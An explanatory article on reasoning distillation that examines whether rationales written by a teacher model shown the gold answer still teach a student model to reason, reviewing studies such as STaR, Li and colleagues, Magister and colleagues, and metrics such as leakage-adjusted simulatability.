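# Distilling reasoning from a teacher that is shown the correct answer

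## How a small model learns from a larger model's explanations

Reasoning distillation trains one language model, the student, on explanations written by another, the teacher. The teacher is usually large and expensive to run and the student small and cheap, although some developers train a model on its own explanations. In many versions of the method, the teacher's prompt contains the gold answer, which is the answer the dataset records as correct, and asks for an explanation that leads to it. When people later use the student, its prompt does not contain the gold answer. The central question is whether explanations made this way still teach a student to reason.

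### From predicting words to imitating reasoning

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it and repeats. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, writes the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

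$$P(x) = \prod_{t} P(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numerical settings, so that the model assigns a higher probability to the texts in the training data. The penalty for each token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. A token given a probability of 50% has a penalty of 0.69, and one given 1% has a penalty of 4.6.

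Supervised fine-tuning is the same operation on a smaller, chosen dataset of prompts and desired responses. Lambert notes that the loss function is also the same, except that developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write responses rather than predict questions. This training makes the model more likely to write text like that in the dataset, without checking whether the responses are true or their logic is sound.

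That text can include reasoning. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put a few worked examples before a question and found that large models then wrote out intermediate steps and answered more accurately. In one question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they also showed steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. Researchers call such a series of steps a chain of thought. When the examples placed the chain after the answer, accuracy was about the same as with no chain. A broader term is rationale, which means any text offered as the reasoning for an answer, from a single sentence to the very long chains of current reasoning models.

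In 2022, only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more gained from chain-of-thought prompting, while smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical chains. Distillation was a way around that limit. Small models have since become far stronger. Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, scored 95.2% on MATH-500, a benchmark of competition problems, in tests by Lee, Lee and colleagues (*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, 2026).

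### The pipeline

*Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (Ho, Schmid and Yun, 2022) sets out a method that has changed little since. The method starts with a dataset of questions *q*, each with a gold answer *a*.

1. The teacher writes a rationale *r* for the question *q*.
2. The developer joins the rationale and the answer into one text, (*r*, *a*), and stores it as the desired response to *q*.
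3. The developer fine-tunes the student on these pairs, so that it learns to produce first *r* and then *a* from *q* alone.

If *y* stands for the tokens of *r* followed by those of *a*, the student's loss on one example is

$$L = -\sum_{t} \log P_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid q, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The sum runs over every token of the target, and a rationale has far more tokens than an answer. In Lee and colleagues' training data, the median chain written without seeing the answer is about 24,700 characters long, while the final answer is a number or a short expression. Almost all of the training signal therefore comes from the rationale, so any flaw in how the teacher produces rationales affects the text the student learns to imitate.

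The word distillation comes from an older technique in which the student matches the teacher's full probability distribution over next tokens. Here the student gets only the text the teacher produced. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, give two reasons for using only the text: the owners of proprietary models often withhold the probabilities, and models from different families split text into tokens differently.

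Early experiments found large gains. Ho and colleagues used a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 as the teacher and raised a 6.7-billion-parameter student from 5% to 33% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. The benefit is less certain with newer students. Kajitsuka and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematical rationales, and in most configurations the student became less accurate than before distillation. Distillation usually helped on a selection of tasks where teachers led students by more than 30 percentage points. Because one distilled student can beat another while both are worse than the model they started from, an experiment on rationales should also report the student's score before distillation.

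### Three ways to obtain a rationale

The recipe does not specify what the teacher's prompt contains. *Explanations from Large Language Models Make Small Reasoners Better* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared three options, and two questions show how they differ. The first is the cafeteria problem, whose gold answer is 9. The second is "Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?", from a prompt in *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Its choices are mouth, grocery cart, super market, fruit basket and fruit market, and the gold answer is grocery cart.

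In answer-blind generation, the teacher's prompt contains only the question. For the apple question, the teacher might write the two sums above and answer 9. For the grape question, it might write that grapes are fruit and people keep fruit in a fruit basket, so the answer is fruit basket. The developer then applies a correctness filter, a program that deletes rationales whose final answer doesn't match the gold answer. In this case it keeps the apple rationale but deletes the grape one. Many developers sample several rationales per question and keep those that pass, which is called rejection sampling.

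A rationale can pass the filter even if its reasoning is wrong. On Date Understanding, a task about calendar dates, Ho and colleagues found reasoning errors in 27.6% of the teacher's rationales that ended correctly. Wei and colleagues read 50 correctly ending chains for grade-school word problems and found only two that had reached the answer by coincidence. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the models and tasks differ, but Ho and colleagues warn of the problem for multiple-choice questions in particular. With five options, a faulty rationale has a fair chance of reaching the correct answer, while it will seldom reach the correct number in a word problem.

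In answer-conditioned generation, the prompt gives the teacher the question and the gold answer, and the teacher writes a rationale connecting them. If the given answer is grocery cart, the teacher can write that shoppers carry their goods to the till in a cart, so the grapes must be there. If the given answer is 9, it can write the same two sums as before. It can also write that the cafeteria has 9 apples because it used some and then bought more, which describes the right events without calculating the answer. This method produces a rationale for every question, and Li and colleagues kept all of them. Lee and colleagues filtered theirs for correctness, but point out that such a chain is correct by construction.

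Rescue combines the two. The teacher first attempts every question without seeing the answer. It solves the apple problem, and the developer keeps that rationale. It fails on the grapes, so the developer asks the question again with "grocery cart" marked as correct and keeps the new rationale. Zelikman and colleagues introduced this second step, which they call rationalization, for a model that trains in repeated rounds on its own output. Li and colleagues used it with a separate teacher and a smaller student.

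When the teacher's prompt includes the correct answer, the developer removes the answer from the prompt before training the small model. For the question about grapes, the stored example contains the original question and the teacher's rationale, as if the teacher had needed no hint. A dataset that includes rationales written with and without the answer has no labels to distinguish them.

### Why practitioners show the answer

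The correctness filter skews the dataset towards easy questions because, as *DART-Math* (2024) points out, harder questions yield correct responses less often. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a model specialised in mathematics, solved about 40% of the problems in one collection almost every time and failed on about 18% almost every time.

Sampling more often helps only up to a point. If the teacher solves a question with probability *p*, the chance that *k* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a question that the teacher solves once in a hundred tries, there is still an 85% chance that sixteen attempts all fail. *DART-Math* describes a scheme that keeps sampling until hard questions have their quota of correct responses, without showing the teacher the answer. This takes more computation, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training,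 and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) lists computational demand among the main drawbacks of rejection sampling, especially for large models. A prompt that includes the correct answer usually produces a usable response on the first attempt.

The missing questions are also the ones the student could learn the most from. Zelikman and colleagues found that their training loop stopped improving the model when it wasn't shown the correct answers to questions it had failed, because a question the model cannot solve adds nothing to the next round. Experiments by Kajitsuka and colleagues support this indirectly. Stronger teachers produced better students mainly because they supplied more correct examples, and to a lesser degree because they reasoned better.

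Showing the answer also requires no new data. Anyone who can run a correctness filter already holds the gold answers. Many datasets, moreover, lack the separate chain that a reasoning model writes before it responds, and this has become a practical problem for people who adapt such models to their own tasks. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, fine-tuned four reasoning models on chemistry questions whose responses held an explanation and the final answer but no separate chain. The models could quickly stop producing a usable chain of their own. A teacher that explains recorded answers can fill in the missing reasoning for an entire dataset and leave no gaps. (Twist and colleagues also found a cheaper remedy, which is to leave the missing reasoning out of the loss.)

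These are good reasons, but they depend on the assumption that a rationale ending in the correct answer is good training material no matter how the teacher arrived at it. Lee and colleagues tested that assumption on mathematics and code and found it false.

### Support, dependence and derivation

A rationale might be good because it supports its answer, because the student's answer depends on it, or because a solver could have found it without being shown the answer. Papers often use "faithful" or "consistent" loosely for any of these three properties, and a method that achieves one may not improve the others.

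A rationale is consistent if it supports the answer it is paired with. "Grapes are a fruit and grow on vines, so the answer is grocery cart" is inconsistent because the facts about grapes, though true, give no reason to choose a grocery cart. A consistent rationale need not be correct. For example, the argument that people keep fruit in a fruit basket supports the answer "fruit basket", even though that answer is wrong.

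Faithfulness means that the model's answer depends on the rationale it wrote. It is a property of the trained student's behaviour, so reading the training data can't establish it. *SCOTT* (Wang et al., 2023) distinguishes faithfulness from consistency and describes how a student can be unfaithful by using correlations between questions and answers in these datasets as a shortcut. For example, if the words "checking out" in a question are enough for the student to choose "grocery cart", it may write a sensible rationale about shopping and then give the answer it would have given anyway. One can test for this by giving the student a rationale that argues for "fruit basket" and checking whether its answer changes.

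A rationale is a derivation if each step follows from the steps before it and someone who had only the question could have found it. The cafeteria sums meet this definition. But if the question is which two primes multiply to 8,633, a teacher with the answer in its prompt can write only that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Anyone can verify the answer by checking the multiplication, but the rationale isn't a derivation, because a solver without the answer would have to try one prime after another up to 89, and the rationale includes none of that search.

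A correctness filter compares only the final answers, so it does not check the reasoning. Training on rationales that are consistent with their answers does not guarantee a faithful student, meaning one whose answers depend on its rationales. The student can learn to write excellent rationales and still reach its answers by a shortcut. Even a faithful student may not derive its answer, because the rationale it follows may start with a guess.

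The teacher has the gold answer as privileged information during training, but the student receives only the question at test time. A student trained on the line about 89 and 97 can copy its form by naming two factors at once and multiplying them, but it has no way of knowing which two to name for a new number.

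## How teachers are asked to explain a known answer

Each token depends only on the text before it, so the gold answer can shape an explanation only if it comes before the explanation. Developers have added the answer to the prompt in several ways, and the choice affects whether a program can still check what the teacher wrote.

### Where the answer goes in the prompt

The original GPT-3 wasn't trained to follow instructions, so people prompted it with a pattern to continue. Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, wrote prompts containing 8 to 24 worked examples, each with a question, its gold answer and an explanation. Each prompt ended with a new question and its gold answer, leaving GPT-3 to write the explanation. In one of their tasks, the model reads two sentences and decides whether the second is true, false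 or neither, given the first. In one example, the first sentence was "A dog carries an object in the snow" and the second was "A dog is asleep in its dog house". The prompt then gave the gold answer, "false", and the word "why?", and GPT-3 wrote "A dog cannot carry something while asleep".

Wiegreffe and colleagues wanted people to rate GPT-3's explanations and weren't making training data. In pilot studies, they had found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer it defended. Supplying the gold answer removed that problem. Raters often preferred GPT-3's explanations to ones crowdworkers had written, which made the format attractive to people who needed many explanations.

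Li and colleagues adopted it to train a student. Their answer-blind and answer-conditioned prompts use the same seven worked examples and differ only slightly. One example asks what people use to absorb extra ink from a fountain pen. The answer-blind prompt gives the reasoning first (the answer must be something that absorbs ink, and blotters are designed to absorb liquids), then the conclusion that the answer is blotter. In the answer-conditioned prompt, "blotter" comes straight after the list of choices, and the same two sentences of reasoning follow under the heading "Explanation".

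A correctness filter has nothing to compare with this order, because the developer supplies the answer and the teacher never states its own. A teacher with no good reason for "blotter" still produces an explanation, which goes into the dataset.

Zelikman and colleagues wrote "(CORRECT)" beside the right option in the question and provided worked examples that gave a rationale followed by the answer. The model is given the answer but must write its reasoning and then state an answer again, so a program can still filter out rationales that end in a different answer. For sums, they put the correct total after the word "Target" and had the model write out the addition digit by digit before repeating the total. They note that for some tasks it may be hard to find a suitable way to add the hint.

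Magister, Mallinson and colleagues also kept the filter in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (2022). Each of their eight worked examples gives the question, then the target answer, then the chain of thought. Newer models can do the task from an instruction, without worked examples. Lee and colleagues appended the gold answer to the problem and asked for a reasoning trace that arrives at it.

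### STaR's second attempt

Zelikman and colleagues' STaR is the best-known version of rescue. It trains GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, on its own rationales. On multiple-choice questions, each round goes as follows.

1. The model reads ten worked examples and attempts every training question without a hint.
2. A program keeps the rationales that end in the gold answer.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the program adds the hint, and the model writes a new rationale and answer.
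4. The program keeps the new rationale if its answer is now correct.
5. The program deletes the hints, merges the two sets of rationales and fine-tunes a fresh copy of the original GPT-J on them. The resulting model starts the next round.

On CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge, accuracy was 68.8% without steps 3 and 4 and 72.5% with them. A GPT-3 model thirty times the size, fine-tuned to answer directly, scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%. The run with hints also had ten more rounds of training, so the hints may not have caused that gain.

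Hints also added different amounts of training data on the two datasets. By the end of the CommonsenseQA run, the model solved 78.2% of the training questions unaided, and hints supplied rationales for another 8.5%, or about two in five of those it had failed. On GSM8K, hints added only 0.5% of the training set, or fewer than one in a hundred of the failed problems. Even when shown the answer, GPT-J rarely wrote a solution that reached it. A CommonsenseQA rationale only has to name the marked option out of five after a sentence or two, while a solution to a GSM8K word problem has to reach the right number through several calculations.

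Without hints, the CommonsenseQA model solved 69.7% of the training questions, so rescue also seems to have helped it solve more of them unaided. Some of that improvement may come from memorization, since each round's model had already trained on many of the same questions. The higher score on held-out questions suggests that memorization isn't the whole explanation.

The hints were most useful for addition. With worked examples alone, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, and after one round with hints it got 32%. Without hints, it generally did badly on sums of one length until it could do sums one digit shorter, whereas with hints it learned several lengths at once. Digit-by-digit addition has essentially one correct form, so there are few ways to write a plausible justification without doing the calculation.

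Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling more rationales with more randomness, without ever showing the answer. The resulting models were worse than those trained without rescue. The extra randomness produced more rationales that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, and in arithmetic the written working became nonsense. Sampling ten outputs also took about ten times as long as sampling one. These results come from a small 2022 model that could barely do the tasks, so they are weak evidence about teachers that can solve most of the questions.

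In all of these experiments, the alternative to a rescued rationale was no rationale for that question. STaR's gains therefore show that a rescued rationale can be better than nothing, but not that it is as good as an answer-blind rationale for the same question. (Lee and colleagues later measured a substantial cost in accuracy from answer-conditioned chains in mathematics.)

By 2023 the technique was standard enough that Yu, He and colleagues gave it a section in their survey, *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies*. They note that it is used only when the model's answer is wrong, so the model never retries a faulty rationale that happens to reach the right answer.

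### One student, three sources of explanations

Li and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison. Their teacher was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, and their main student was T5-base, which has 220 million parameters. They named the three sources of explanations COTE (answer-blind, with a correctness filter), RP (answer-conditioned, with no filter) and CROP (rescue, which uses the RP explanation wherever COTE has none).

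The student learned two tasks at once. In the first it read a question and gave the answer alone. In the second it read the same question and wrote an explanation, in one of three arrangements: the explanation by itself, the answer followed by the explanation, or the explanation followed by the answer. The training loss was a weighted sum,

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{answer}} + (1 - \alpha) L_{\text{explanation}}$$

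and Li and colleagues chose the weight α separately for each setting, from 0.1 to 0.9. They used CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA (yes/no questions that need several facts) and OpenbookQA (four-option science questions). The table gives the student's accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs. The third column is a student trained on answers alone.

| Dataset | Second task | No explanations | COTE | RP | CROP |
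|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Explanation only | 63.05 | 63.78 | 63.78 | 64.05 |
| CommonsenseQA | Answer, then explanation | 63.05 | 64.05 | 64.14 | 64.50 |
| CommonsenseQA | Explanation, then answer | 63.05 | 63.88 | 63.69 | 63.75 |
| StrategyQA | Explanation only | 58.60 | 60.26 | 60.52 | 60.26 |
| StrategyQA | Answer, then explanation | 58.60 | 60.52 | 60.79 | 60.61 |
| StrategyQA | Explanation, then answer | 58.60 | 60.26 | 60.79 | 61.05 |
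| OpenbookQA | Explanation only | 58.08 | 59.48 | 60.44 | 59.04 |
| OpenbookQA | Answer, then explanation | 58.08 | 58.68 | 59.52 | 60.40 |
| OpenbookQA | Explanation, then answer | 58.08 | 60.68 | 60.64 | 59.64 |

Every student trained with explanations did better than the student trained without them, by 0.6 to 2.6 points. Part of that gain may come from how Li and colleagues chose α. On CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA, they chose it using the same questions on which they report accuracy, and the student trained without explanations had no α to tune. OpenbookQA had a separate test set, and the gains there were about the same size.

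The source of the explanations made almost no difference. Averaged over the three arrangements, the scores for COTE, RP and CROP differ by at most 0.6 points on any dataset. The widest gap in a single row is 1.7 points, between COTE and CROP on OpenbookQA, where the five COTE runs had a standard deviation of 2.1 points. On StrategyQA the largest gap is 0.8 points, which is fewer than two questions in an evaluation set of about 230. CROP produced the best score on two datasets and COTE on the third, which Li and colleagues take as support for using answer-conditioned explanations as a backup. But the differences are so small that another set of runs could easily change the order.

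The design also makes it hard for a difference to appear. Li and colleagues measured accuracy on the first task, in which the student answers without writing an explanation. Training on the explanations could affect that answer only by changing the parameters the two tasks share, so a student that learned to write poor reasoning would not have to rely on it at test time.

The filter also did little harm to the COTE student's training. When GPT-3 reasoned before answering, it got 73.7% of the CommonsenseQA evaluation questions right, so the filter probably left around a quarter of the training questions without an explanation. The student still trained on the answers to those questions, and only the explanation part of the loss was missing. In a pipeline where the student has to reason before answering, the same filter would remove those questions entirely.

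The questions may not have needed much reasoning either. GPT-3 scored 80.6% on CommonsenseQA and 83.0% on OpenbookQA when it answered directly, but only 73.7% and 72.6% when it reasoned first. If a question mainly tests recall of a fact, it matters less whether a teacher could have derived the answer without seeing it.

Explanations helped more with fewer training questions. With 50 CommonsenseQA questions, CROP explanations raised accuracy from 21.9% to 29.3%, and with 400 they raised it from 44.5% to 46.6%. Li and colleagues ran this test only with the best combination for each dataset, so it doesn't compare the three sources.

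### More usable chains from PaLM

Magister and colleagues gave the strongest early argument that seeing the answer improves the reasoning itself. Their main teacher was PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. It answered 59.98% of the GSM8K training questions correctly without the answer in its prompt, and 79.37% with it.

A model could achieve such a rise by copying the given answer onto the end of the same faulty chain. Magister and colleagues checked for this by comparing some of the chains PaLM wrote with and without the target. They found that most of the benefit came from chains in which PaLM had corrected a single wrong step or filled in a missing one.

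A chain repaired this way can still be a derivation. If a model makes a multiplication error in the third step and uses the known total to correct it, each step now follows from the one before, and a solver without the answer could have written the same text. PaLM was well placed to make such repairs because it could already solve most of these problems and many of its failed attempts were nearly correct. A teacher that can't begin to solve a problem has no such attempt to repair, and the finding doesn't show what it would write instead.

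Even with the target answer in the prompt, about a fifth of PaLM's chains didn't end in it, and the filter removed them. That left chains for 5,337 of the 6,725 training questions, roughly 1,300 more than PaLM would have supplied without the target.

The student, T5 XXL with 11 billion parameters, scored 21.99% on GSM8K after training on these chains. It scored 8.11% after training on answers alone and 19.94% after training on the solutions written by people that come with the dataset. So the chains were usable, and slightly better for this student than the human solutions even though there were fewer of them. On StrategyQA the results went the other way. The student trained on answers alone scored 68.12%, the one trained on PaLM's chains 67.15%, and the one trained on GPT-3's chains 63.77%, while the reasoning supplied with the dataset gave 71.98%. (The paper's text attributes the 71.98%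 to distillation, but its table and a later passage assign it to the dataset's own reasoning.)

Magister and colleagues did not train a student on the chains that PaLM wrote without the target. The rise from 59.98% to 79.37% therefore measures how many questions end up with a usable chain, not how well those chains teach. More chains do help, since the student scored 11.22% with a fifth of them and 21.99% with all of them. But an extra 1,300 chains could raise a student's accuracy even if each one taught a little less than a chain written without the target. Without a student trained on chains of that second kind, nobody can separate the effect of having more chains from the effect of how well each one teaches.

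### Pipelines of 2026

Lee and colleagues describe a popular fix for failed sampling, which is to show the teacher the answer. This fix appears even in work that criticises using teachers that are shown the answer. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *One Student, Many Teachers*, argue that a teacher with the gold answer in its prompt justifies the answer instead of deriving it, and that the student learns to do the same. They think the risk is greatest when the gold answer is short and has no worked steps.

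Two of their four training sets fit that description. The biology questions came with only the placeholder "the correct option is X", and the tool-use examples contained bare commands with no reasoning. Ma and colleagues had found that training on such data reduced the student's reasoning to restating the answer. They therefore gave a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, each question with its verified answer and asked it for a faithful derivation. Together the two sets have 4,251 training examples.

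This doesn't strictly contradict their argument, which is about what is in the teacher's prompt while it scores the student's work. Their own teacher's prompt doesn't include the answer at that stage, but the teacher was trained on texts that the large model wrote with the answer available, so the habit they warn about could enter one step earlier. After the large model wrote each text, a program attached the gold answer, and Ma and colleagues write that the reasoning and answer therefore agree by construction. Attaching the gold answer ensures that the stated answer is correct, but not that the reasoning supports it.

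A vision-language pipeline from the same summer shows teachers the answer only for the hardest questions. In *Teaching the Way, Not the Answer*, Xiang, An and colleagues (2026) needed reasoning chains for ViRL39K, a training set of questions about images. Their teachers, Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B-Thinking and Gemini 3.0 Pro, first answered each question several times without help, and a program kept the shortest correct response. If no response was correct, the teachers tried again with room for longer ones. If that also failed, the pipeline could use what Xiang and colleagues call a reverse-thinking pass, in which the teacher sees the answer and constructs a coherent chain backwards from it. The program then checked the final answer again and stored the chain with the original question and no sign of the hint. Xiang and colleagues, like Ma and colleagues, argue against revealing answers to teachers.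 They used these chains for ordinary supervised fine-tuning, one of the methods they compare with their own.

Papers don't always make clear whether the teacher saw the answer. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, train models to predict the outcomes of Chinese criminal cases. Most datasets of these cases contain the facts and the court's decision but no reasoning, so a stronger model writes a rationale in four steps, covering the facts, the statutes, the charge and the sentence. The student learns to produce that rationale along with the decision. The section on this stage doesn't specify whether the teacher's prompt includes the decision. Without it, some rationales will support a charge that the court didn't bring, unless a filter removes them. A teacher that is shown the decision can justify it in every case, even when no one would have predicted the sentence from the facts alone.

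Developers face a similar choice with agents, which are models that carry out a task through a long series of actions. A log may record an agent's actions without its reasoning, so the "answer" to explain is the next action. *CoT-Factory* (2026) describes a way to fill in the reasoning without asking a teacher to justify the recorded action. At each point in a log, the teacher reads the history, reasons and chooses its own action. Developers then train another model to produce the teacher's reasoning from the history and the teacher's chosen action. That model learns from reasoning the teacher produced while choosing an action, which may differ from what the teacher would write if asked to justify one.

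The teacher doesn't have to choose the action in the log, so there is no need to sample from it repeatedly until it does. In one example, the recorded action is to write an audit of a software release, but the teacher inspects the project's history first. The trained model still has to explain the recorded action, so it will sometimes have to give reasons for actions the teacher would not have taken at that point.

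## Whether the explanations support the answer

A correctness filter checks only final answers, so it can't show whether an explanation supports its answer. The simplest way to find out is to have people read the explanation.

### What raters thought of GPT-3's explanations

Wiegreffe and colleagues had GPT-3 explain given answers to 250 CommonsenseQA questions and 250 items from natural language inference, the two-sentence task with the sleeping dog. Three crowdworkers rated each explanation on a scale from −1 to 1. For a yes/no question, a mean of 0 means that half the ratings were "yes", and 0.5 means that three-quarters were. The table also gives ratings for explanations that people had written for the same items, taken from the existing datasets ECQA and e-SNLI.

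| Is the explanation... | GPT-3, CommonsenseQA | People, CommonsenseQA | GPT-3, inference | People, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grammatical? | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| factual? | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| adding new information? | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| supporting the answer? | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| acceptable overall? | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

GPT-3's explanations had almost perfect grammar and were mostly true, but they often added no information beyond the question and answer. On natural language inference, raters said that the explanation supported the answer in slightly fewer than half of the ratings. The CommonsenseQA score for support is inflated because raters judged support only for explanations that they had already said contained new information.

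All three raters accepted 46.3% of the CommonsenseQA explanations and 31.5% of those for inference. GPT-3 wrote these with greedy decoding, always taking the most likely next token. When it wrote four more explanations per item with some randomness, 79.5% of the CommonsenseQA items and 51.2% of the inference items had at least one that all three raters accepted. So GPT-3 could often write an acceptable explanation even when its greedy one wasn't.

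The raters didn't agree well enough for small differences to mean much. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement, is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. For support, it was 0.45 on CommonsenseQA but 0.04 on inference. For new information, it was close to zero on both tasks.

Overall acceptability is also a poor measure of how well an explanation supports the answer. It correlated more strongly with grammar (0.31) than with support for the answer (0.22), and hardly at all with new information (0.05). Raters thought the human explanations for CommonsenseQA gave more information and better support than GPT-3's, yet accepted far fewer of them. Many of the human explanations were ungrammatical. They also argued against the other answer options, which the raters couldn't see.

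Wiegreffe and colleagues then checked whether GPT-3 could explain answers that it would not have given. Without the gold answer, it got 50.8% of the CommonsenseQA questions right. Raters found its explanations equally acceptable whether or not it had answered correctly, but the score for supporting the answer was 0.7 for questions it had got right and 0.3 for those it had got wrong. On inference the scores went slightly the other way, though the raters barely agreed with one another about whether the explanations supported the answers. In rescue, the teacher explains answers only to questions it has failed, so these explanations may look as good as its others but support their answers less well.

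### How an explanation can fail

Wang and colleagues began their work on SCOTT with a smaller check of the same kind. They read 100 explanations that GPT-3 had written for StrategyQA and judged that 42% gave no information beyond the question and 37% did not justify the answer. Between 42% and 79% of the explanations were therefore faulty, depending on how much the two groups overlap. GPT-3 had seen the gold answers, since the prompts in their paper state the answer and then ask "Why?".

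One of those prompts asked why a Bengal cat can't survive on pancakes alone. GPT-3 wrote that a Bengal cat cannot survive eating only pancakes. The other asked why petroleum products sometimes enclose material from an aloe plant. GPT-3 wrote that aloe is a plant, and that plants are made of cells, which are made of molecules, which are made of atoms. This is all true but has nothing to do with petroleum.

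The paper's appendix has more examples, from GPT-NeoX, the 20-billion-parameter teacher in the main experiments. Wang and colleagues picked cases where raters preferred the output of contrastive decoding, so the examples show kinds of failure but not how common each is.

Some explanations are circular. GPT-NeoX's explanation of why workers at Nissan's headquarters eat with chopsticks consists of the claim that they do, made twice, and the fact that people use chopsticks in China, although the headquarters is in Japan. Others give an irrelevant fact. GPT-NeoX's explanation of why pickles are bad for high blood pressure gives the number of calories in a dozen pickles, but the relevant fact is that they contain a lot of salt.

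In some explanations, the premises contradict the conclusion. Asked why Sam Harris doesn't worship Shiva, GPT-NeoX wrote that Harris is a Hindu and Shiva a Hindu god, and concluded that Harris does not worship Shiva. Harris is an atheist, and if he were a Hindu, that would suggest he does worship Shiva. GPT-NeoX also wrote that the US Constitution protects the rights of animals and would therefore offend PETA, an animal rights group.

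Contradictions are probably the worst of these for training. A student that relied on the rationale about Harris would answer "yes", and the loss would penalize it because the gold answer is "no". The student can lower its loss by ignoring the rationale and working from the question. A circular explanation, by contrast, trains the student to state an answer before giving any reason for it.

Kang and colleagues ran into this second problem in their work on Chinese criminal cases. The teacher saw the court's decision along with the facts, according to an appendix to their paper. In early experiments, they found that the teacher put the outcome first and reasoned backwards from it when they didn't constrain how it wrote. Lee and colleagues later counted how often reasoning chains in mathematics state the answer early.

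### Sound explanations can still be poor training data

A careful reader can spot all of these faults, but an explanation that passes a careful reading can still be of little use to a student. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026), the student reads a person's health record and predicts whether dementia will appear in it within five years. A teacher that saw both the record and the correct outcome wrote the rationales. A clinical expert scored a sample of them for logic, medical correctness, relevance to dementia and fidelity to the record. The average scores ranged from 7.00 to 8.67, which Su and colleagues consider high.

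Students that learned to write such a rationale before predicting did much worse than students trained on the outcome alone. Their mean ROC-AUC was 0.604, against 0.734. (ROC-AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a random person who develops the disease than to a random person who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

Su and colleagues suggest that the rationales cite real risk factors that are also common among people who never develop dementia. A writer who already knows the outcome only has to show that the record fits it, and the same record might fit the other outcome almost as well. Putting the rationales after the prediction avoided the harm they did when they came first. A student built on Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.814 with the rationales after the prediction, 0.738 with the same rationales before it, and 0.782 with no rationales.

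Su and colleagues didn't train any students on rationales written without the answer, so their results can't show that seeing the outcome caused the damage. Such rationales can lower accuracy too. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, had GPT-3.5 reason through questions from 18 tasks and kept the rationales that reached the correct answer. These passed a brief quality check. Training LLaMA-2-7B on them, rather than on answers alone, greatly improved its accuracy in mathematics but lowered it on 11 of the 18 tasks.

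### Testing explanations on a second model

Another test is to give the explanation to a second model, called the simulator, and see whether it predicts the answer better. The gain is the explanation's simulatability:

$$\text{Acc}(q, r \to a) - \text{Acc}(q \to a)$$

The first term is the simulator's accuracy given the question *q* and the rationale *r*, and the second is its accuracy given the question alone. If the simulator gets 60% of the answers right from the questions alone and 85% with the rationales, the gain is 25 points. The facts about aloe and atoms would produce no gain, and a rationale like the one about Sam Harris could make the gain negative.

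The trouble is that "the answer is grocery cart" scores extremely well. It gives no reason for the answer, but the simulator only has to copy it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this leakage, and their metric, LAS, corrects for it. They train the simulator with the question or the explanation sometimes missing, so that it can also make a prediction from the explanation alone. If that prediction is right, the explanation counts as leaking. They then work out the average gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and give the two groups equal weight:

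$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

Suppose that 80% of a teacher's rationales leak and raise the simulator's accuracy by 30 points, while the other 20% don't leak and raise it by 5. The raw gain is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25 points, but the LAS is (30 + 5) / 2 = 17.5. If 95% of the rationales leaked and the gain within each group stayed the same, the raw gain would rise to 28.75 points and the LAS would still be 17.5.

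So a teacher can't improve its LAS just by leaking more often. But leaking explanations still count for half the score, and explanations that only state the answer can earn a large gain within that half. Hase and colleagues don't think leakage makes an explanation bad, because a good explanation often makes its answer obvious. They estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time in a CommonsenseQA dataset and 97% of the time in e-SNLI. When 97% of explanations leak, half of the score depends on the other 3%, which makes the score unstable. Their best model on the inference task had an LAS of 6.74, with a margin of error of 4.53.

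Three of the paper's authors acted as simulators on 600 examples to test whether a model was a fair substitute for a human. Their judgements of leakage correlated moderately well with the model's (0.53), but the gains on individual examples correlated less well (0.29). Crowdworkers also rated some of the explanations, and their ratings didn't follow LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. Answer-conditioned explanations may therefore be rated highly partly because they contain the answer.

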